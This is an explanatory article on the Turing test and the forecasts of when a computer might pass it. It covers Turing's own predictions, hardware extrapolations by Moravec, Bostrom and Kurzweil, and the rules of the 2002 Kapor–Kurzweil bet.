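# Will a computer pass a Turing test by 2029? Hardware, software and the evidence so far

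## The Turing test and Turing's forecast of 1950

The Turing test is a text-only conversation in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, when digital computers were only a few years old. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would be able to mislead an average judge a good part of the time. People still disagree about whether any machine has passed, partly because Turing described the test in more than one way and later users added their own rules. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass by the end of 2029.

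Forecasts that a computer will pass the test usually depend on views about both hardware (the physical machines) and software (the methods and algorithms that would let them converse intelligently). In his own forecast, Turing was confident about the hardware but much less confident about the software.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with something people could observe. He started from a three-player parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge (Turing's "interrogator"), who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal who they are. If the judge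 asks about hair, the man might reply that his is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman can say that she is the real woman, but this helps little, because the man can type the same thing.

Turing then put a machine in the man's place. He argued that typed conversation separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so the machine does not need artificial skin. It also lets the judge bring up almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the candidate declines to write, and a chess problem, which it solves. Another asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the candidate gives an answer that is wrong by 100.

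The paper leaves some doubt about whom the machine should imitate. The machine replaces a man who was imitating a woman, and some commentators have concluded that it must imitate a woman too. But a few pages later Turing restated the game with a man in the woman's place. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman, and cites his later remark that the machine "has to try and pretend to be a man". On this reading, the game is a three-party test in which the judge faces one machine and one human foil (Copeland's word for the real person in the comparison) and says which is the human.

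Turing described a different arrangement, the two-party test, in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury questions a single candidate. It judges many times, and sometimes the candidate is a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Turing had already mentioned the game without the human foil in his 1950 paper, where he likened it to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote.

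The choice of version affects the result. In a two-party test a generous judge can call every candidate human, so a machine may often be judged human and still seem less human than people do. In a three-party test the judge has to choose between the machine and a person, so judging the machine human means judging the person to be the machine. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, regard the three-party version as harder and more rigorous. They add that it is the only one for which Turing supplied a benchmark.

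### What counts as a pass

That benchmark is a comparison, so it has no fixed pass mark. Turing asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often when a machine plays the game as when a man and a woman play it. If judges pick the wrong player in 40 of 100 man–woman games, a machine does well enough by misleading similar judges about 40 times in 100. If men deceive the judges only 15 times, 15 is enough for the machine as well. Copeland argues that Turing began with the man–woman game because the scoring depends on it. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges had called the same game a "red herring". Copeland's reading is stronger, since Turing wrote that his question about the two error rates replaces "Can machines think?", and answering it requires playing both games. Few experimenters have done so; Temtsin and colleagues are an exception.

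Most later tests use a fixed mark, often a win rate of 50%. The win rate is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A judge who guesses will pick the machine half the time, so a 50% win rate means that the judge can't tell the machine from the human foil. This standard is sensible, but it isn't Turing's, and it may be stricter or looser than his depending on how well men imitate women.

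The other familiar figure, 30%, comes from Turing's forecast, in which the average judge has no more than a 70% chance of being right and therefore errs at least 30% of the time. The computer scientist Jim Gray took this as the pass mark in his Turing Award lecture, published as *What Next?* (1999). He tried to reconcile it with Turing's comparison by saying that the judge in the man–woman game seems in practice to be right about 70% of the time, but he gave no data for this. The organisers of a 2014 contest also used the 30% mark, as Bawagan (2021) recounts in *Physics World*. Temtsin and colleagues object that this turns a prediction into a scoring rule, and Turing's 1950 wording supports them. He was estimating how far machines would have come by a certain date, and did not say that machines that had come that far would have passed.

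For example, a machine that wins 35 of 100 three-party games passes the 30% mark but not the 50% mark. Finding out whether it meets Turing's own standard would require running the man–woman game with the same sort of judge.

### The forecasts of 1950 and 1952

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He measured storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is equivalent to counting bits. A store of 10^9 bits is 125 megabytes. The computer then working at Manchester had about 165,000 bits, so Turing was assuming a machine with about six thousand times as much storage.

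Turing did not say how many judges or games there should be, and he did not add until 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves reads the 30% as a way of putting that change of attitude into round numbers, and the whole test as a thought experiment whose conditions Turing kept varying to answer his critics. This reading has some support from Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who called the paper propaganda and remembered Turing reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. Whatever else he meant by the forecast, it has a date and a threshold, so it can be checked.

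Turing was far more cautious in a radio discussion in January 1952, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. That means 2052 at the earliest, more than two decades after the deadline in Kapor and Kurzweil's bet.

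Proudfoot concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. This seems right if passing means surviving unlimited questioning. The two estimates are then compatible, because one concerns a five-minute chat in which the judge still usually identifies the machine, and the other a contest with no such limit. But they don't fit together perfectly, since the 1950 game did not bar any questions either, and standing "any chance" sounds like a lower bar than misleading three judges in ten. Turing may have grown more doubtful between the two estimates. Anyone who cites him as having predicted a pass by 2000 should say which test they think he meant.

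### Storage, speed and programming

Turing could treat hardware and software separately because he had worked out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right instructions, can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states. Such a computer has a store, a unit that carries out operations, and a control that makes it follow a table of instructions. Since nobody needs to build a special conversation machine, Turing asked whether an ordinary digital computer could play the game well if it had adequate storage, suitable speed and "an appropriate programme".

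Turing expected storage to be a minor problem. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He leaned towards the low end, and believed that people use only a very small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking and most of the rest for visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, about half the size of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already build a store of 10^7 bits, so capacity would have to grow a hundredfold in fifty years.

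*Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) found Turing's memory forecast on time, because personal computers with 128 megabytes of main memory became common around the end of the millennium. In 1999, Gray called Turing's technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic" but his forecast for machine intelligence optimistic.

Turing thought that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough. Their parts that could be compared to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he counted this as a margin of safety. But he was comparing single components, and a brain has billions of nerve cells working at the same time. Later forecasters paid much more attention to compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a system, and to price-performance, the computing speed that a given sum of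 money buys. Gray's version of price-performance multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation and divides by the price of the system over three years.

That left the program, and here Turing wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He even estimated the labour. He himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job:

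1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

This is just enough to fill the store he had in mind, provided that the digits are binary. The calculation assumes no days off and, as Turing remarked, that nothing goes into the waste-paper basket. With weekends off, the sixty programmers would produce about 780 million digits. A single programmer would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to do the whole job. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

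Sixty workers is a small staff for such an ambitious project, so the size of the task was perhaps a smaller worry than whether they would know what to write, which the estimate takes for granted. Turing sounded less sure of that, and of the storage, in a 1951 letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints. He called the gap between machine and brain largely a quantitative matter and thought that closing it might take more storage than anyone would ever have. Then he added: "Perhaps we may have enough capacity, but just won't find an appropriate programme."

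### The child machine

Turing proposed a faster method, which was to have the machine learn. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers who try to program an adult mind directly have to supply the results of all three by hand. If they programmed only a child's mind, a teacher could supply much of the rest. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be fairly easy to program. He guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

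Turing did not expect an experimenter to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, try to teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can also think of a change that might fix it. Evolutionary computing also searches for good programs or designs by repeated variation and selection, but it usually replaces the experimenter's judgment with an automatic score.

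A neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, learns in a different way, by adjusting the strengths of its connections based on examples. Turing also came close to this idea in a 1948 report, which, as Copeland notes, described an infant's cortex as an unorganised machine that suitable training could organise. His 1950 paper left the design of the child machine open. He wrote that it might be as simple as possible, or might have a complete system of logical inference built in.

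Turing proposed teaching the machine with rewards and punishments, but noted that these convey little information, since each "yes" or "no" gives the pupil at most one bit. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take a great many blows. So the teacher would also need a way to give the machine instructions in some language. Turing warned that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine, whereas a programmer doing an ordinary computation aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

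It is debatable how much learning mattered to the test itself. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that a machine built to do well on a range of tests, but unable to learn, would give itself away by repeating the same mistakes. He also said that arranging its education so that it grew into a form decided beforehand would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves infers that a program written in advance to imitate people is irrelevant to the test. But the 1950 rules don't require the machine to have learned anything, and IEEE Spectrum reports that Turing, on the radio in 1952, allowed it "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. It is safer to read the child machine as his advice on how to build a machine that could pass. By 1950 he had tried this himself and taught one child machine a few things, but he admitted that his method was too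 unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

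## Forecasts from computer hardware, 1988–2005

Turing compared the speed of a single electronic part with that of a single nerve cell. From the 1970s onwards, some forecasters compared whole computers with whole brains to predict when human-level machines would arrive. They estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, and worked out when an affordable machine would match that rate.

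For a time, almost all published forecasts were based on computer hardware. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, knew of only three forecasts by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computer power to the level of the brain. Two were by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz.

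### Estimating the brain's speed

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons (nerve cells), that each has 1,000 connections on average, and that each connection performs about 200 calculations a second. Multiplying these gives:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He called these values conservatively high, but noted that other estimates ran both higher and lower.

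The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate with different values in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He assumed 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second along each, and five bits per signal. For the whole brain, that comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He regarded this as close to an upper limit because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal distinguishable from noise, so much of the activity is redundant. He relied on Moravec for his lower limit of 10^14.

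Moravec used a different method. Instead of counting events inside the brain, he asked how much computing it takes to do the same job as a piece of nervous tissue whose job is well understood. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion. It reports on about a million patches of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. So matching the retina takes:

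10^6 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec put the retina's processing at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its processing at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, which is 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure.

Moravec looked to chess for support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS at chess, about a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two figures agree. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so the agreement is weak evidence.

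Moravec's own estimate had also been rising. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls starting in the early 1970s with about 10^12 operations per second, which he got by comparing switching events in brains and circuits. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

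Critics doubted that the retina could stand in for the rest of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange that also includes Hanson (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. He also preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which is only 1,000 to 10,000 times higher in the brain than in the retina. He concluded from this that Moravec's estimate was too low, though a smaller multiplier than Moravec's would reduce the estimate. His alternative calculation, which counted signals between columns of cortical cells, did give a higher figure of 10^16 events per second.

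Moravec replied that two small neurons take the same resources to grow as one twice the size, so volume should be the better guide. He accepted that the retina is atypical. He thought his estimate could be too high, because vision matters so much to survival that the retina may be unusually efficient for its size. But it could also be too low, because the retina has to be thin and transparent, and tissue without that constraint may perform better.

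Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that structures inside each neuron, called microtubules, might take part in computation and raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec's method starts from what the retina as a whole achieves, so it already includes whatever goes on inside the cells, unless the retina produces results that nobody has noticed. Kurzweil's method is open to the objection because it assumes that the connections between neurons do the computing.

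Later estimates have not settled how much computing power is needed. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom calculated from the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to simulate brain tissue in great detail, that simulating a whole brain would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Grace (2015) cites a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom that put the requirement at 10^18 for a simulation in which each neuron sends realistic pulses. That is ten thousand times Moravec's figure, but it is for copying a brain cell by cell. A machine that only has to converse like a person might need much less, particularly if Turing was right that the higher kinds of thinking use a small fraction of the brain.

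### Extending the trend

The forecasters needed a rate of improvement to turn one of these figures into a date. Most started from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Bostrom complained that the law's exact meaning was unclear, since people quoted different doubling times and applied it to speed as well as density. For forecasting, he recommended restating it as exponential growth in price-performance.

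Bostrom's own dates are for the fastest supercomputers. The record in December 1997 was 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower limit of 10^14. He expected supercomputers to reach that limit between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether their speed doubled every 12 or every 18 months. For the upper limit he gave 2015 to 2024, which fits the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines.

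Moravec asked when computing power equal to a human brain's would cost about $1,000, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any human can do. Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, short of the brain's power by a factor of nearly a million, or twenty doublings. At one doubling a year they would close that gap in about 2017, and at one every 18 months in about 2027. Moravec expected this to happen in the 2020s, and in any case before 2030.

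Both men worried that the trend might not last, Bostrom more so. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, and he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. His dates for the upper limit, 2015 to 2024, therefore fall after the period for which he trusted his method. He also noted that chip research already cost $20 to $30 billion a year, and that progress could slow once this spending levelled off.

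Moravec answered such worries by pointing to earlier predictions that had failed. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles arguing that progress was about to end because chips would overheat, atoms would creep through the crystal, and the details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Engineers then solved these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. Many similar articles appeared in 1996, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometres. Moravec expected them to be wrong for the same reason, and named possible successors to the ordinary transistor, such as quantum dots, which work better as they get smaller. His history shows that experts can be too pessimistic about their own field, but not that a replacement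 will always be ready in time.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil tried to give a general reason for exponential progress with his law of accelerating returns, which covers evolution of any kind, biological or technological. He argued that each stage produces better tools, which the next stage uses to advance faster. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the rate of growth itself.

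In Kurzweil's simple mathematical model of computing, the speed that a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the amount of computing they do. If spending stays constant, more knowledge leads to faster computers, which add to knowledge faster, so speed grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the result is what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

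Kurzweil saw this pattern in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He fitted a curve to the data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 this gives 10^−5 calculations a second, or about one a day. For 2000 it gives 2.5 billion a second. It reaches 2 × 10^16 towards the end of 2023, so Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain "around the year 2023". Elsewhere in the same essay he expected personal computers to reach that capacity by around 2020.

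Kurzweil assumed that the acceleration would continue. His formula for the curve gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. He also assumed that machines after 2000 would do the kind of calculation that neural networks need, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation. That difference is equivalent to about six years of hardware improvement.

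Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law would end, by 2019 at the latest. But he counted integrated circuits, the technology it describes, as the fifth in a series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off, and a new technology has taken over each time the last one levelled off. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Critics objected that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He replied that human ingenuity is not used up in this way and that the physical limits were more than a century off.

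The strongest part of Kurzweil's argument is the historical record, since growth did continue through four changes of technology. His mathematical model adds less, because he measured neither of its two proportionalities and many other curves that fit the twentieth century would diverge widely in the twenty-first. His own projection soon became slower. Under the 2001 formula, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second in about 2026. His 2005 book expected this in the early 2030s, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

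### How much the dates move

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, but under exponential growth such errors have little effect on the forecast date. Ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024, so an estimate that is a thousand times too low makes the forecast ten years too early if price-performance doubles every year, and 15 years too early if it doubles every 18 months. On Kurzweil's accelerating curve, the forecast is about eight and a half years too early.

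In 1988 Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he raised the target to 10^14 operations per second for $1,000, a hundredfold increase in speed per dollar. His date was still about 2030, because new data had persuaded him that computing prices were falling faster.

An error in the doubling time throws the forecast off by more. The table shows when $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a brain's under different assumptions. It starts from the 2.5 billion calculations a second that Kurzweil's formula gives for $1,000 in 2000, keeps each doubling time constant, and treats everyone's "operations" as equivalent, which is only roughly true.

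| Operations per second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec, for 1988) | 2012 | 2018 | 2024 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2023 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom, upper limit) | 2025 | 2038 | 2050 |

If computing power doubles every year, a ten-thousandfold difference between estimates of the brain's computing power shifts the forecast date by 13 years. Keeping Kurzweil's estimate for the brain but assuming that computing power doubles every two years delays the date by 23 years.

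Moravec later assumed slower progress in hardware. Grace reports that he wrote in 2009 that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990, that a home computer now provided about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. The gap was still a factor of 10,000, or just over 13 doublings, so he was now assuming a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Grace knew of no evidence for this slowdown and found that hardware prices in 2015 were in line with Moravec's earlier estimates.

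### From hardware to a passed test

These dates are all for hardware, and a fast computer can't hold a conversation without a suitable program. Moravec came closest to arguing that the lack of such a program hardly matters. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought ever cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across country. He therefore blamed AI's slow progress on slow computers, and expected programs to improve as fast as researchers got better machines. His former adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had held that existing computers were sufficient and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

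Hanson, an economist, objected that Moravec had picked favourable cases. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition did improve with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on speed. They worked on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster hardware to help with those. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by imitating only the conscious surface of thought, and that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous speed and enormous knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still thought that computer power was determining the rate of progress.

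In the same exchange, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch said that speed was only one necessary condition, and that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised very fast logical inference but little had come of it. Moravec answered that scale matters more than most researchers thought. He pointed out that a human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, while computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain.

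An early test came in 2005, when IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain, within the period that Bostrom had forecast. Bostrom noted this in his postscript and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In Moravec's defense, AI researchers didn't have the use of such machines. Still, the hardware was now fast enough, at least by the lowest estimate, and nobody knew what program to run on it.

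Bostrom had allowed for this, estimating in 1997 that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to imitate them. He called this "a wild guess". In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 at less than 50%.

Kurzweil also wrote that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". By 2005 he was using an estimate of 10^16 for the brain and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. His general trend line reached that level in 2025, but he moved the date five years earlier by counting on special-purpose chips and idle Internet-connected computers. He expected the software, which he hoped to derive from brain scans, about a decade after the hardware, and so predicted that a computer would pass a Turing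 test by 2029.

Kurzweil gave much less support for the decade he allowed for software than for his hardware date. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his reasoning, brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans and models were doubling in size about as often, and researchers were quickly turning new data into working models. But he didn't convert these trends into a number of years or compare them with the speed of hardware progress. His argument implies that software would come quickly in some sense, but doesn't show that it would come by 2029.

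## The 2002 wager between Kapor and Kurzweil

Kurzweil (2014) recalls in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* that he first named 2029 as the date for a pass in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By his account, AI experts who met at Stanford University soon afterwards thought a pass would take hundreds of years, if it ever came. In April 2002, before his 2005 book came out, he bet money on the 2029 date against Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who also doubted that a computer would pass soon.

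Under the terms recorded in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) announced the bet in *Wired* magazine and gave the stake as $10,000, presumably counting only one man's share.

Kapor and Kurzweil's wager was the first on Long Bets, a public register of predictions that the writer Stewart Brand and the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly had just unveiled in San Francisco, according to The Oakland Tribune (2002). Long Bets treats the stakes as a donation to the Long Now Foundation, which invests them, keeps half of the growth for running costs and adds the other half to the eventual payment. The odds are always even, so the bet shows only that each man thought he was more likely than not to win. Kapor seems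 to have been much surer than that. In 2008, Kelly wrote in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that Kapor had recently offered to double, triple or quadruple the stake, with Kurzweil or anyone else.

### The rules

Kurzweil prepared the rules in consultation with Kapor, and they published them as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). They took months to agree on the rules and had to define "human" and "machine", because some people might have computers in their brains by 2029.

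The bet defines a human as a biological person without machine enhancements to their intelligence, whether from an implant or an external computer, and without genetic enhancement beyond the human level of 2001. The organisers, judges and human foils must all meet this definition. Read literally, the rule on external computers might exclude anybody who uses a computer to help them think. Kapor and Kurzweil probably wanted to stop people from getting help during the test, but the organisers would have to decide. The computer cannot use biological neurons, but it can use any other technology, including artificial imitations of neurons.

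A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve or name a substitute, and the two members choose a third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position. If either bettor is unavailable and hasn't named a substitute, the foundation looks for the person who best represents the views in his 2002 essay.

The committee chooses three judges and three human foils. The judges should not know the foils, either personally or by reputation. Kurzweil and Kapor set no other qualifications, so the judges could be AI researchers or people who have never thought about the subject. In 1952, Turing had wanted judges who were not experts on machines.

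In each trial, every judge interviews all four candidates (the computer and the three foils) by text chat for two hours each:

3 judges × 4 candidates × 2 hours = 24 hours of interviews

A session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews, and the computer takes part in 18 of those hours. Each interview lasts two hours, compared with five minutes in Turing's forecast. All the candidates try to seem as human as they can and are allowed to invent their life stories.

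The judges then vote in two tests, and the computer must pass both. In the "human determination test", each judge calls each candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the computer human. In the "rank order test", each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle of its three ranks, must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

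Suppose that judges 1 and 2 call the computer human, judge 3 calls it a machine, and they give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The computer passes the human determination test but fails the rank order test, because its median rank of 2 is higher than foil C's but lower than those of the other two foils. If judge 2 had ranked the computer just above foil B instead of just below it, the computer's median would be 3 and foil B's would be 2. The computer would then pass, even though judge 3 identified it as the computer and ranked it last.

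In the human determination test, as in a two-party test, a generous judge can call every candidate human. The ranking compensates for this weakness because a judge can't put all four candidates at the top.

### Calling a session and changing the rules

Kurzweil, his designee, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before 2029 and choose which computer to test. An individual who calls a session must arrange the funding. The foundation need not hold more than two of these early sessions if it finds that more would be too much work. Kurzweil and Kapor exempted the final session, in 2029, from the funding requirement but did not say who would pay for it.

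Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. For Kurzweil to win, somebody must therefore enter a capable computer in the test. The only exception comes from the general rules of Long Bets, under which the bet is settled if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. If they disagree, the Long Now Foundation decides.

Kapor and Kurzweil can change the rules by agreement, and the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. A change is allowed only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, infeasible, or in conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. Whether a rule is unfair or conflicts with that aim is a matter of opinion, so these limits are less strict than they appear.

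Kurzweil and Kapor required at least three trials in a session but never specified how many the computer must pass. A computer with an even chance in each trial would pass at least one of three trials seven times in eight, but all three only one time in eight. The rules also don't specify whether the same judges sit in every trial, and judges who had already met the computer would have an advantage the next time. The committee writes the detailed procedures, so it would presumably settle both questions, and its third member might have the deciding vote.

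In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test at an event with five-minute conversations, and people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning the bet. Kurzweil called this premature, partly because naive judges are easy to fool in such a short time. The Long Now Foundation asked Kapor on Twitter whether the event was rigorous enough to settle the bet. He answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

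### Kapor's argument

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) first noted that a judge may bring up art, science, personal history or relationships, and may connect them through unusual analogies. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since these depend on remembering facts. He thought it much less likely that a machine could match human imagination, and suspected that people who expected this underestimated human beings.

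Kapor's main argument was that computers can't have human experiences. People have bodies, perceive and act on their surroundings, feel emotions that shape what they can think, and are aware of themselves. He held that computers have none of these traits, so a smart judge could expose them by asking about such things as tastes and smells. But the judge and the candidate exchange only text, so the lack of a body matters only if it shows in what the computer types, and people often write convincingly about things that have never happened to them.

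Kapor answered that the computer would have no way to learn what to type. Kurzweil expected it to acquire knowledge by reading, but people learn mostly from experience. Most of what they know about moving, perceiving and feeling is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words and have never written it down. A machine that had scanned a whole library would lack this knowledge. Kapor thought that it might know many facts, but that a judge could easily tell it from an ordinary person.

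The psychologist Robert French had already made a more precise version of this objection. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), French accepted Turing's claim that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but treated whether people could soon build one as a separate question. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argued that a judge can ask "subcognitive" questions, which probe the associations a person builds up over a lifetime. For example, most people could say at once whether an invented word sounds more like a medicine or a sweet, without knowing why. French concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do. He thought such questions could even reveal physical differences between the candidates. In *Dusting off the Turing test*, he wrote that by 1995 most serious AI researchers had stopped talking about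 machines passing even the text-only test.

Readers can learn things from people's writing that the writers never state, though Kapor assumed they couldn't. Few English speakers could explain why they say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but almost everyone who writes English follows the pattern, so a reader with enough examples could pick it up. Nobody knew in 2002 how much of people's knowledge about bodies and feelings leaves similar traces in text.

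Kapor also pointed to AI's record. In the 1950s programs began to approach human performance at draughts and at proving theorems in geometry, and researchers expected further successes that did not come. In the 1980s investors backed companies built on expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists. The programs were fragile and worked only in narrow areas, and the companies failed. This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of dates. It is weaker evidence against Kurzweil's plan, because he too thought expert systems were the wrong method.

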